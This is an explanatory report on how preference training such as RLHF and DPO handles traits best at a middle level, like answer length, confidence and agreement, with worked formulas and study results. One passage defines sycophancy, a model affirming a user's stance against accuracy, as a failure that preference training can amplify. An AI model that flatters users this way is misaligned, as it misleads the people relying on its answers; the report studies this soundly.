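# Preference training for traits that can be both too weak and too strong, such as verbosity and assertiveness

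## What are these traits, and how does preference training work?

In preference training, developers show a language model pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and adjust the model to produce answers more like the better one. This stage usually comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to follow instructions from worked examples. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT. Developers rely on preference training for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone and helpfulness. Several of these qualities, including an answer's length, confidence and readiness to agree with the user, can be too weak or too strong.

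Suppose a user asks when to plant tomatoes outdoors. "After the last frost" is correct, but a beginner may need more than four words. A sixty-word answer could add that nights should stay above about 10 °C and that seedlings need a week of gradual exposure to the open air. An eight-hundred-word answer could also cover soil chemistry, staking and blight, but the user would have to search it for when to plant. The sixty-word answer is best for most people who ask.

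An answer's confidence can vary separately from its length. "Plant them on 20 May" is too confident because the user has not said where the garden is. "It is hard to say, as many factors play a part" is not confident enough, since gardeners know a lot about when to plant. "Late May is usually safe in southern England; elsewhere, go by the local date of the last frost" is about as confident as the facts justify.

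### Traits with a best level in the middle

The trait level of an answer is how much of a trait it shows, such as its word count or how firmly it asserts a claim. A trait has an interior optimum when its best level lies between the extremes. A judge has a single-peaked preference when they have one favourite level and like an answer less the further its level is from that favourite in either direction. A reader who wants either one line or a full tutorial, and dislikes everything in between, has a preference with two peaks instead.

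Correctness is different because an answer can't be too correct. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts asking who the president of the United States is with asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. The first question has a right answer, while the second is a matter of preference.

The best level of confidence depends on whether the answer is right. The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). A hedged answer signals doubt or qualifies its claim. By this ranking, more confidence is always better if the answer is right and always worse if it is wrong. A middle level can be best only because it is not certain,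 when the model answers, whether the answer is right.

Suppose, for example, that a confident right answer is worth 3, a hedged right answer 2, silence 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −6. If p is the chance that the answer is right, a confident answer is worth 9p − 6 on average and a hedged one 3p − 1. Silence is then best when p is below one third, hedging when p is between one third and five sixths, and a confident answer when p is higher. Other values would move these thresholds, and if the penalty for confident errors were small enough, hedging would never be the best choice. A related term, calibration, means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated model is right about seven times in ten when it claims 70% confidence.

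An example in OpenAI's Model Spec shows how an answer can be too assertive or not assertive enough. A user asks why one company wants to acquire another, and the acquirer has never officially given its reasons. OpenAI marks both a flat statement of the motive and a reply that everything is speculation as violations. The approved answer gives the reported reasons, offers another possible one, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything.

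Agreement with the user can also be too strong or too weak. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied stance even when it conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment. The opposite fault is stubbornness, where a model keeps its answer even though the user has given good evidence for changing it. How a model disagrees also matters. When a user assumes that the Earth is flat, OpenAI's approved reply states the scientific consensus and asks why the user is interested. A reply that apologizes and then refuses to "endorse" the claim is just as accurate but counts as a violation. OpenAI has since revised the document this example comes from, and an update of 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

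### The best level moves with the prompt

How long and how firm an answer should be depends on the question. The Model Spec illustrates this with two requests for an MD5 hash, a fixed-length code computed from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model can recall it. OpenAI treats a bare, confident answer as fully compliant and adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor flaw. A model is unlikely to have memorised the hash of "gremlin", so the approved answer admits doubt and recommends a dedicated tool. A hedged guess is a violation, and an unhedged guess is worse.

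The right length also depends on the request. OpenAI's guidance for spoken conversation calls for a few sentences when a user asks how similar humans and chimpanzees are, but several paragraphs when a user asks for a detailed explanation of the causes of the First World War, for which a short summary is inadequate. *YapBench*, the benchmark in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), measures excess length on prompts for which a brief answer is enough. The amount of excess varied by prompt type. Models added formatting and explanation to answers to one-line technical requests, and context and restatement to answers to plain factual questions. A single verbosity score for a model doesn't show these differences.

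The relationship between answer length and accuracy can change shape depending on how a model receives the evidence. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) tested models on questions about visual scenes and sorted each model's answers into five groups by length. When the models received all the evidence in one turn, accuracy peaked in the middle group, at 0.558, 0.577, 0.589, 0.544 and 0.408 from shortest to longest. When the same evidence arrived over several turns, accuracy fell from 0.493 in the shortest group to 0.410 in the longest. The grouping compares each model with itself, but it does not hold the question fixed. Harder questions may draw both longer answers and more mistakes, so these figures do not establish that changing the length of a given answer would change its accuracy.

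People also differ in how long they want responses to be. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analyzed feedback on AI responses and found that 7% of participants asked at least once for a shorter response and 24% asked at least once for a longer or more detailed one.

### From preference pairs to a trained model

Preference training starts with a model that already follows instructions. Lambert describes it as one stage of a longer process in current practice, which may also include reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Standard preference training has three steps.

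The first step is to collect preference pairs. The starting model produces two answers to a prompt, and a person or another AI model marks the better one. Developers prefer to take both answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models write differently and the labels are most useful when they cover the kind of text the model will produce.

In the second step, developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single number, its score. They commonly build it from a language model by adding a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into that number. To connect scores with labels they need an assumption about how judges choose, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

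P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. The log-odds of preferring A equal r(A) − r(B). Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)). Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities or the training loss.

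Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that human judges violate the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry formula. For example, the formula implies consistent orderings, but people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which can happen when a different attribute decides each comparison. The formula doesn't specify how the score depends on a trait, so the score may keep rising with length or peak at sixty words. An ideal-point model does assume a peak, because it assumes that the answer closer to the judge's favourite level of the trait tends to win.

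The third step changes the language model itself. Developers look for the model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. For each answer, take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of this value over answers drawn from the trained model. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when the trained model favours answers that the starting model would almost never have given. The weight β controls how strongly training penalises this divergence. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to always give the highest-scoring answer, even when the reward model's score for that answer is unreliable.

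This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

new probability = starting probability × exp(r / β) / Z

For each prompt, Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see the effect on the tomato question, suppose the starting model has just three possible answers and the reward model scores the middle one highest.

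| Answer | Score | Starting probability | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 words | 0 | 60% | 38% | 3% |
| 60 words | 1 | 30% | 52% | 92% |
| 800 words | 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 4% |

In this report, a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Some researchers use the inverse. Shapira and colleagues divide the KL penalty by β instead of multiplying it by β, so a larger β means stronger optimisation in their notation, and their β of 10 corresponds to 0.1 here.

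The solution also shows how a mild preference can become a near certainty. Training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). At β = 1, this factor equals the odds that judges prefer A to B under the Bradley-Terry assumption. At β = 0.1, it equals those odds to the tenth power, so a 73% preference multiplies the relative odds by about 22,000. This is harmless if the scores peak at the right length, but if they keep rising with length, it favours the 800-word answer and can cause overshoot, in which a trait moves from one side of its best level to the other. Real training only approximates the formula because a language model has too many possible answers to list. In practice, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples answers, scores them and adjusts the model in small steps.

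### Two shorter routes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't need a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula because both answers in a pair share a prompt, leaving a loss that developers can apply directly to the language model. Each update raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, with a larger effect for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both answers often fall, but the losing answer's probability falls further.

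Lambert also gives a before-and-after example from Tülu 3, an openly released family of models. When asked what RLHF is, the version without preference training wrote four plain paragraphs. The DPO version gave similar information at greater length, with numbered lists and bold headings, even though its developers used a variant of DPO that controls for length. One pair of answers can't establish a trend, but it shows how the method can change a model's style.

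Best-of-N draws N answers to a prompt from an unchanged language model, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimisation. Shapira and colleagues show that this method also reweights the starting model's answers. If U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, selection multiplies that answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), ignoring ties. With N = 16, an answer at the top becomes 16 times as likely, and an answer at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the KL-regularised solution also depends on their size.

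### What a label leaves out

All three methods start from the same kind of label, which carries little information. As Lambert stresses, the winning answer need not be good in any absolute sense; both answers may be wrong, or both too long. The label also does not record why the other answer lost. If a judge prefers 120 words to 40, the judge's favourite length might be 100 words, 120, or 500. If the same judge then prefers 120 words to 400, the longer answer may have been too long, or it may have contained a mistake. For a trait that is best at some middle level, developers need to know whether the losing answer had too much or too little of it, which the label does not show.

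## Do people really do best with, or prefer, a middle level?

Researchers can look for the best level of a trait by offering people several levels and measuring how they respond, but the result may depend on which response they measure. People may choose one level when they compare answers side by side, be satisfied with another after weeks of use, and get the best results, such as a correct decision or a good grasp of a lecture, from a third. Preference pairs record only what people choose. If the most helpful level is lower than the chosen one, a model that fits its preference labels perfectly can still give users worse results.

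### Liking, lasting satisfaction and benefit

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied a trait close to agreeableness called relationship-seeking, which is how far an AI model behaves as if it wants a relationship with the user. In the experiment, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly released model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the versions by adding or subtracting different amounts of a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal representations that they had tied to behaviour such as joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the user. The dose ran from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (warmest). In a separate check with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking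 rose in line with the dose, and the text stayed about equally coherent.

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the model was from 0 to 100. These ratings peaked at a dose of +0.5 and were lower at +1. The researchers fitted curves with squared and cubed terms for the dose, which allow for a peak but don't force one. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between participants produced the pattern. With only five doses, though, the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and +1. The median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 on the same scale.

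The appeal of warmth also faded. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. People tired of the warm versions and slowly came to like the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed, with the warm versions ahead by 0.22 points on average (95% interval −1.85 to 2.29). Using a warm version rather than a cold one for a month did not measurably change participants' emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that preferences collected in single interactions overestimate how much people will like this behaviour in the long run. This inference is reasonable, but each participant used only one version, so nobody compared two side by side.

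Continued use is a poor substitute for asking people whether they are satisfied. Over the month, participants grew sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness increased faster with the warm versions, even as those versions became less engaging. About 23% of participants grew more attached to the model while liking it less. A developer who measured satisfaction by return visits would probably count many of them as satisfied.

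People may also prefer more help than is good for them. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, recruited 30 people at the University of Michigan who found note-taking difficult. Each watched three lecture videos of about nine minutes, each with a different aid: a live transcript, a short summary about every 15 seconds, or, in the most automated version, structured notes every minute or two. Participants could drag this material into their own notes, and then took a closed-book test of five questions. They scored highest with the short summaries and lowest with the structured notes, and the difference was statistically significant. Yet they liked the structured notes best because these took the least effort.

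In this task, participants did best with a middle level of assistance but preferred the highest level. The experiment was small, and the aids differed in timing as well as in how much work they did. Structured notes arrived up to two minutes after the lecturer spoke, which may have made them harder to learn from.

### Answer length and spotting errors

Only one of the experiments here looked for a helpful answer length. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge whether a model's answers to 15 questions adapted from the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking were correct. Each answer gave a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the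 researchers sorted them afterwards into short, medium and long thirds.

| Model's answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Correct | 71% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 79% (54–93%) |

*Estimated share of participants' judgments that were right, with 95% intervals.*

When the model was correct, length made little difference. When it was wrong, participants did best with medium-length answers, but their score of 54% was only slightly better than chance. They accepted most of the wrong answers when these were very short or very long.

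A peak at medium length requires lower accuracy for both short and long answers. If the three estimates for wrong answers are treated as independent, accuracy for medium answers is about 2.3 standard errors higher than for short ones and about 1.8 higher than for long ones, so the drop on the long side is less certain. A bigger problem is that the researchers did not assign lengths at random. Each question had one answer of one length, so the three length groups shared only seven wrong answers. If one medium-length answer contradicted itself more obviously than the rest, it could have produced much of the peak. The statistical model allowed for some questions being harder than others, but about two questions per group are too few for such differences to average out. Friedman and colleagues propose a better test, with answers of about 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information.

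### Longer answers win side by side

When people choose between two answers, they tend to pick the longer one. The largest body of evidence comes from Arena, a website where users submit a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used about 115,000 of these votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much users value different features of an answer. They controlled for formatting, tone, source model and factual accuracy, which another AI model scored from 0 to 10. They estimate that a user with average tastes picks an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival 60% of the time. The same user picks an answer with a perfect accuracy score over one that scores 7 only 57% of the time.

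These results do not contradict the error-detection experiment, because the two studies used answers of very different lengths. The average Arena answer had 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly four times as many as the longest answer in the experiment. Fradkin and colleagues measured length on a logarithmic scale, and the spread in their data suggests that an answer one standard deviation longer is about three times as long. People also chose between answers in one study and checked them for errors in the other, so the best length could differ even if both studies had used answers of similar length.

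The Arena analysis could not have found a peak. It gives length a value of

b × log(length)

where b is a number that varies between users and prompts. If b is positive, a longer answer is always better, and if b is negative, a shorter one always is. No value of b gives a favourite length in between. Suppose that every user liked 1,500 tokens best and that most answers were shorter than that. The longer answer would usually be closer to the favourite and would usually win, so the estimate of b would be positive. The 60% figure therefore shows that users would like most answers to be longer, but not that they would go on preferring longer answers without limit. The researchers were more flexible about accuracy, for which they estimated a separate value for every step on the ten-point scale. A similar set of steps for length could have shown a peak.

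An experiment with lawyers comes closer to testing whether people prefer a middle level. For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality: intermediate, good and excellent. In 1,530 comparisons, lawyers preferred the answer of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. The answer of higher intended quality was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so these votes alone can't separate the effect of quality from that of length.

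To separate them, the researchers reversed which answer was longer. They left the excellent answer unchanged and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, which exceeded the excellent answer by as many words as the old version had fallen short. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 2,000. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of the new pairs. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 26.7 points with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 41.1.

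The excellent answers won less than half the time. If the lawyers' favourite length had been close to that of the excellent answers, the extra words should have lost the weaker answers votes, and the excellent answers should still have won more than half. This is evidence against a peak in preference near that length, though only twelve lawyers took part and the test did not include much longer answers. The new versions may also have used the extra space for useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were partly responding to content, not just length.

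Yang and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the excellent answers' original lead to length and the rest to other qualities. This split is accurate only if being longer helped the excellent answers as much as being shorter later hurt them. That would not be true if extra words matter less as answers grow. Going from 1,000 to 1,500 words would then gain more votes than going from 1,500 to 2,000, and some of the lead attributed to quality would actually be due to length.

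In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the better and nearly always longer answer more often as the gap in word count grew, but less often when the gap was largest. When the researchers sorted the pairs into four groups from the smallest gap to the largest, the rates were 64.0%, 67.1%, 70.7% and 65.7%. With about 380 comparisons per group, the final drop could be due to chance.

An older study, *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), found a clearer bend. It had three people judge each of 21,690 pairs of answers in ten Indian languages. Their preference for the longer answer grew with the gap in length, then weakened once the gap passed 100 words. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern when it judged the same pairs. Grouping the pairs by gap allowed the researchers to detect a change of direction, but the gap doesn't show how long either answer was. A 150-word answer against a 20-word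 one has the same gap as a 290-word answer against a 160-word one, and a reader may want more words in the first case and fewer in the second. The answers were also limited to 300 words, and Watts and colleagues suspect that some of the long ones contained gibberish, since models of the time often wrote these languages badly. Readers may therefore have been rejecting bad text that happened to be long.

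### How far tastes differ

An average can hide people who want the opposite. From the Arena votes, Fradkin and colleagues also estimated how much tastes vary between users.

| Feature of an answer | Chance of beating an otherwise identical answer, for a user with average tastes | Users with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation longer | 60% | 9% |
| Contains a table | 54% | 42% |
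| Contains emoji | 52% | 46% |
| Contains tentative hedging | 48% | 37% |

*The hedging figures and the win rate for emoji follow from the study's estimated averages and spreads.*

Most users lean the same way on length, as did the requests in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. But on tables, emoji and hedging, a large minority of users, in some cases nearly half, want the opposite of what the average suggests. A model that adds emoji to every answer because emoji win slightly more often than they lose would annoy 46% of these users.

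How often people prefer the longer answer also depends on the type of request. Fradkin and colleagues summarised each prompt with three scores based on its text. When the second score was one standard deviation higher, the longer answer's win rate rose from 60% to 66%.

To see how much such differences matter, they simulated a service that picks the best of ten models' answers to each prompt, and compared its picks with the answers of the single model that users liked best on average. The service's picks won 54% of the time when it chose using only the prompt, and 65% when it also used the user's tastes.

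The percentages of users are model estimates that assume tastes follow a bell curve. Arena rarely links several votes to the same person, so some of the apparent disagreement between users may come from individuals whose preferences change from day to day. The data also record only whether an answer contained any hedging, so a user who likes one brief caveat but dislikes five could count as either for or against hedging, depending on which answers they saw.

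### Which traits have a demonstrated peak

The strongest evidence that a middle level is best comes from an experiment on relationship-seeking, in which the researchers set the level of the trait, assigned it at random and tested for a curve. People liked the model most at a middle level, but the experiment covered only one model and one country. The note-taking experiment, which had a much smaller sample, supports a middle level of help for learning.

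Some length must be best, because reading takes time and people don't want a book-length answer to a simple question. But it is unclear whether that length falls within the range models usually produce. There is only weak evidence that people spot errors best at a length within that range. None of these studies has clearly identified the length people prefer most in side-by-side choices, and the lawyers' votes suggest that it can be well above the length of a thorough legal answer.

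None of these experiments varied confidence or agreement with the user in steps, so it is still an assumption that a middle level of either is best. The argument for a middle level is based on the model's uncertainty about who is right. It concerns what helps people, who may still choose the more confident or more agreeable of two answers shown side by side.

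## Can pairwise comparisons show where the best level lies?

Pairwise comparisons can locate the best level of a trait when it lies between two extremes, but ordinary preference data often don't reveal it. The Bradley-Terry formula allows the score to rise and then fall as the trait increases, so a flexible reward model can represent a peak, like the one at 60 words in the tomato example. People often blame the Bradley-Terry model for the problem because they mistakenly think it assumes that more of a trait is always better.

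The formula does restrict how preferences fit together. If the log-odds of preferring A to B are 1 and those of preferring B to C are 2, the log-odds of preferring A to C must be 3. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) expresses this condition as a requirement that the log-odds add up to zero when going from A to B to C and back to A. A single judge with one favourite level can meet this condition, but a group of judges with different favourites often cannot.

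A trained reward can therefore miss the best level for three reasons, each needing a different remedy: all the comparisons came from one side of that level, the reward model is too simple to score a middle level highest, or the judges disagree about which level is best.

### The ideal-point model

The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the ideal-point model of choice, in which a judge prefers whichever answer is closer to their favourite trait level. Preference therefore peaks at that level. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to train reward models.

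Real judges are not perfectly consistent, so a noisy version is more useful. Suppose an answer with trait level t is worth

u(t) = −(t − t\*)² / (2τ²)

to a judge whose favourite level is t\*. The number τ measures tolerance: the larger it is, the less the judge minds a given distance from the favourite. With u as the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds that an answer at level t₁ beats one at level t₂ are

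u(t₁) − u(t₂) = [(t₂ − t\*)² − (t₁ − t\*)²] / (2τ²)

= (t₁ − t₂)(2t\* − t₁ − t₂) / (2τ²)

= (t₁ − t₂)(t\* − m) / τ²

where m = (t₁ + t₂)/2 is the midpoint of the pair. If t₁ is the longer answer, the first factor is positive, so the likelier winner depends only on whether the midpoint is below or above the favourite. The table shows this for a judge with a favourite length of 200 words and a τ of 100.

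| Pair (words) | Midpoint | Log-odds for the longer answer | Chance that the longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 150 | 100 | 1 | 73% |
| 50 and 250 | 150 | 1 | 73% |
| 100 and 300 | 200 | 0 | 50% |
| 150 and 350 | 250 | −1 | 27% |
| 250 and 350 | 300 | −1 | 27% |

The 250-word answer is longer than this judge wants, but it usually beats the 50-word answer, which is much too short. A win for the longer answer does not show that the judge would like something longer still. If a judge is perfectly consistent and cares only about length, it shows that the judge's favourite length is above the midpoint of the two lengths compared. For example, if such a judge prefers 120 words to 40, the favourite is above 80 words, and if the judge also prefers 120 words to 400, it is below 260.

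### Comparisons from one side of the peak

If the midpoint between the two answers' lengths is below the judge's favourite length in every pair, the longer answer is always more likely to win. This could easily happen when a starting model writes too briefly and developers draw both answers from it. If the judge is perfectly consistent, the developers would learn only that the favourite length is above the highest midpoint.

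An inconsistent judge's choices reveal a little more, because the strength of the preference changes as the midpoint approaches the favourite. In the example, each extra word adds 0.015 to the log-odds when the midpoint is 50 and 0.010 when it is 100. A straight line through these two values reaches zero at 200, the true favourite. But this extrapolation works only if the utility has the assumed shape. Another judge might value extra words the same way up to 200 and then be indifferent to further length. The two judges would have the same preferences between answers of up to 200 words, so no amount of data from that range could distinguish them. A flexible reward model fitted to choices in that range still gives 800-word answers a score, but the data don't determine it.

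Some common ways of processing labels discard the strengths of preferences. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to preference training, many prominent deployments reduce several judges' choices to a single majority label. Suppose many judges share the tastes in the table. The 150-word and 250-word answers each beat the 50-word answer 73% of the time, so their scores must be equal, which suggests that the score stops rising somewhere between those lengths. A majority vote removes this evidence because it records only that the longer answer won each comparison.

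Synthetic data can cause a related problem. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider winners and losers that come independently from two separate sources, such as a good and a bad text generator. They prove that the resulting preferences always fit the Bradley-Terry model, with a score equal to

log(probability under the good source / probability under the bad source)

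Suppose only length matters, and lengths from both sources follow bell curves with the same spread, centred on 200 words for the good source and 100 for the bad one. The ratio of the good source's probability to the bad source's then rises with length without limit. A reward based on this ratio would favour 800 words over 200, although almost none of the good examples are close to 800 words long.

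The score peaks only if the bad answers vary more in length than the good ones. If good answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and bad answers average 150 words with a standard deviation of 100, the score peaks at about 217 words. This is still above the good answers' average, because the bad answers are shorter on average. To teach a middle level with such data, developers need bad examples that are too long as well as ones that are too short.

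### Rewards that cannot bend

Data from both sides of the peak help little if the reward can only rise or fall. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple case with three answers at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Three answers have six possible rankings, but a reward that is linear in position can produce only two, 0-1-2 and 2-1-0, so it can never rank the middle answer first. Fradkin and colleagues' analysis of Arena votes had the same limitation.

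A reward model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters can match the judges' preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training then finds the closest fit, meaning the one that minimises the average KL divergence between the judges' choice probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result therefore depends on which answers the developers chose to compare.

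Suppose that 80% of comparisons are between answers of 50 and 150 words, and 20% are between answers of 250 and 350 words. The judge in the table picks the longer answer in 73% of the short pairs and 27% of the long pairs. A reward that is linear in length has to predict the same percentage for both, because the gap is always 100 words. The best fit is the weighted average, 64%, so the learned reward rises with length at every length. If the proportions were reversed, the best fit for the same judge would be 36%, and the reward would fall with length at every length.

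The remedy for length alone is simple. Expanding the square in the ideal-point utility gives

u(t) = (t\* × t − t²/2) / τ² + a constant

so a reward that is linear in both length and squared length can represent the peak exactly.

Reward models in use can also fit more than a straight line. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) treats a reward model as a linear function of features computed by a language model. Those features can be curved functions of length, so a reward that is linear in them can still peak at an intermediate length.

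Ge and colleagues ask whether such a reward combines several judges' preferences sensibly, using two axioms from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every judge prefers A to B, A receives the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, the scores follow it. They prove that training linear rewards with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with a wide class of similar loss functions, can violate both axioms.

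In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain how training could overrule a unanimous preference, using a case with only one judge and a cap on the overall size of the reward's weights. To put their case in terms of traits, suppose the judge gives length a weight of 0.2 and accuracy a weight of 1. Answer A is one unit longer than B and equally accurate. Answer C is 0.1 units shorter than B and 0.1 units more accurate. The judge ranks A first, C second and B last.

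Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in length, and the only evidence that accuracy matters is the judge's narrow preference for C over B. Under the cap, training loss is lowest when the weights are about 1.00 for length and 0.06 for accuracy. The reward then ranks B above C, even though the judge prefers C and cares five times as much about accuracy as about length. With several judges, disagreement can have the same effect as the cap, because large score differences add heavily to the loss whenever some judges choose the other way.

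Making the reward model more flexible may not fix these failures. Hollender and Kraiczy show that both axioms can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can also fail for small neural networks with bounded weights. Better data can help more. If the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair, Bradley-Terry training of a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality under some further assumptions, though the majority axiom can still fail.

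Nasipuri and colleagues instead let each answer's score deviate from the linear formula and looked for the smallest deviations that satisfy the axioms. These deviations apply only to answers already in the data, so they also trained a linear reward that needs few of them. On a real dataset with labels from identified annotators, this reward violated the axioms about 16% less often than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry reward.

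Ge and colleagues, and Hollender and Kraiczy, assume that each judge always wants more of some combination of features. A judge can therefore prefer a middle level only if the features already include something like squared length. Their theorems mainly show a risk in trade-offs between traits, where a reward can put too much weight on length simply because length varied most in the comparisons.

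### Judges with different favourites

Even a fully flexible reward model with unlimited data can fail when judges disagree. Suppose five judges compare a short, a medium and a long answer, of 50, 200 and 300 words. Three judges like 50 words best, so they rank short first, medium second and long last. The other two like 200 words best, so they rank medium first, long second and short last. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with colours in place of lengths, to criticise preference training.

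Each judge has a single-peaked preference, but their pooled choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Medium beats long every time, so under the model, short should win much more often against long than against medium. Instead, short beats each of them by three votes to two. The table compares the judges' choices with the model's closest fit when all three pairs are equally common.

| Comparison | Share of judges | Fitted Bradley-Terry model |
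|---|---|---|
| Short preferred to medium | 60% | 42% |
| Medium preferred to long | 100% | 82% |
| Short preferred to long | 60% | 78% |

The reward model gives medium the highest fitted score, at 1.55, compared with 1.24 for short and 0 for long, even though short wins the majority vote against both medium and long.

This is because Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their total number of wins. Across all pairs and judges, medium has 7 wins (2 against short and 5 against long), short has 6 and long has 2. Ranking by total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that preference training follows this rule when the reward model does not know which judge made each choice.

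The proof is short. Let B(y) be the average share of judges who prefer answer y to a randomly drawn alternative z. When the training loss is at its minimum, changing the score of y slightly cannot reduce it, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. This gives

B(y) = average over z of sigmoid(r(y) − r(z))

The fitted model must therefore predict the right overall win rate for every answer, even where it gets individual pairs wrong. An answer's predicted win rate increases with its score, r(y), so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score. The argument assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give every answer any score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to DPO, so it still holds without a separate reward model.

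The majority's choice follows a different rule. The median-voter theorem, usually credited to the economist Duncan Black, states that when voters have single-peaked preferences over one dimension, the median voter's favourite cannot lose a majority vote to any other option. If the alternative is higher, everyone whose favourite is at or below the median votes against it, and they make up at least half the voters. The same holds in reverse for a lower alternative. Here the median judge wants the short answer, and it wins. Training on majority labels would lead to the same result because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, these labels replace the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win.

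Medium is arguably a reasonable compromise, since no judge ranks it last and two judges rank short last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count tends to select such compromises, and they also report the classic criticism that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. A more serious objection is that the result depends on the long answer, which no judge ranks first. If the long answer is dropped, short beats medium by three votes to two and the reward model prefers short, even though no judge has changed their mind about either answer.

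The same reversal can happen gradually. If the developer draws both answers in each pair at random from a pool of short, medium and long ones, medium scores higher than short only when long answers make up more than a fifth of the pool. Changing the language model that supplies the answers can therefore change which length appears best.

The labels also don't show which answer would be best for the judges as a group. Suppose the three who prefer short would be nearly as happy with medium, while the other two find short useless. Medium would then have the higher average utility. If instead the three strongly disliked medium and the other two hardly cared which they got, short would have the higher average. All five judges would give the same labels in both cases. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* concludes more generally that developers cannot learn the average reward from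 anonymous preferences.

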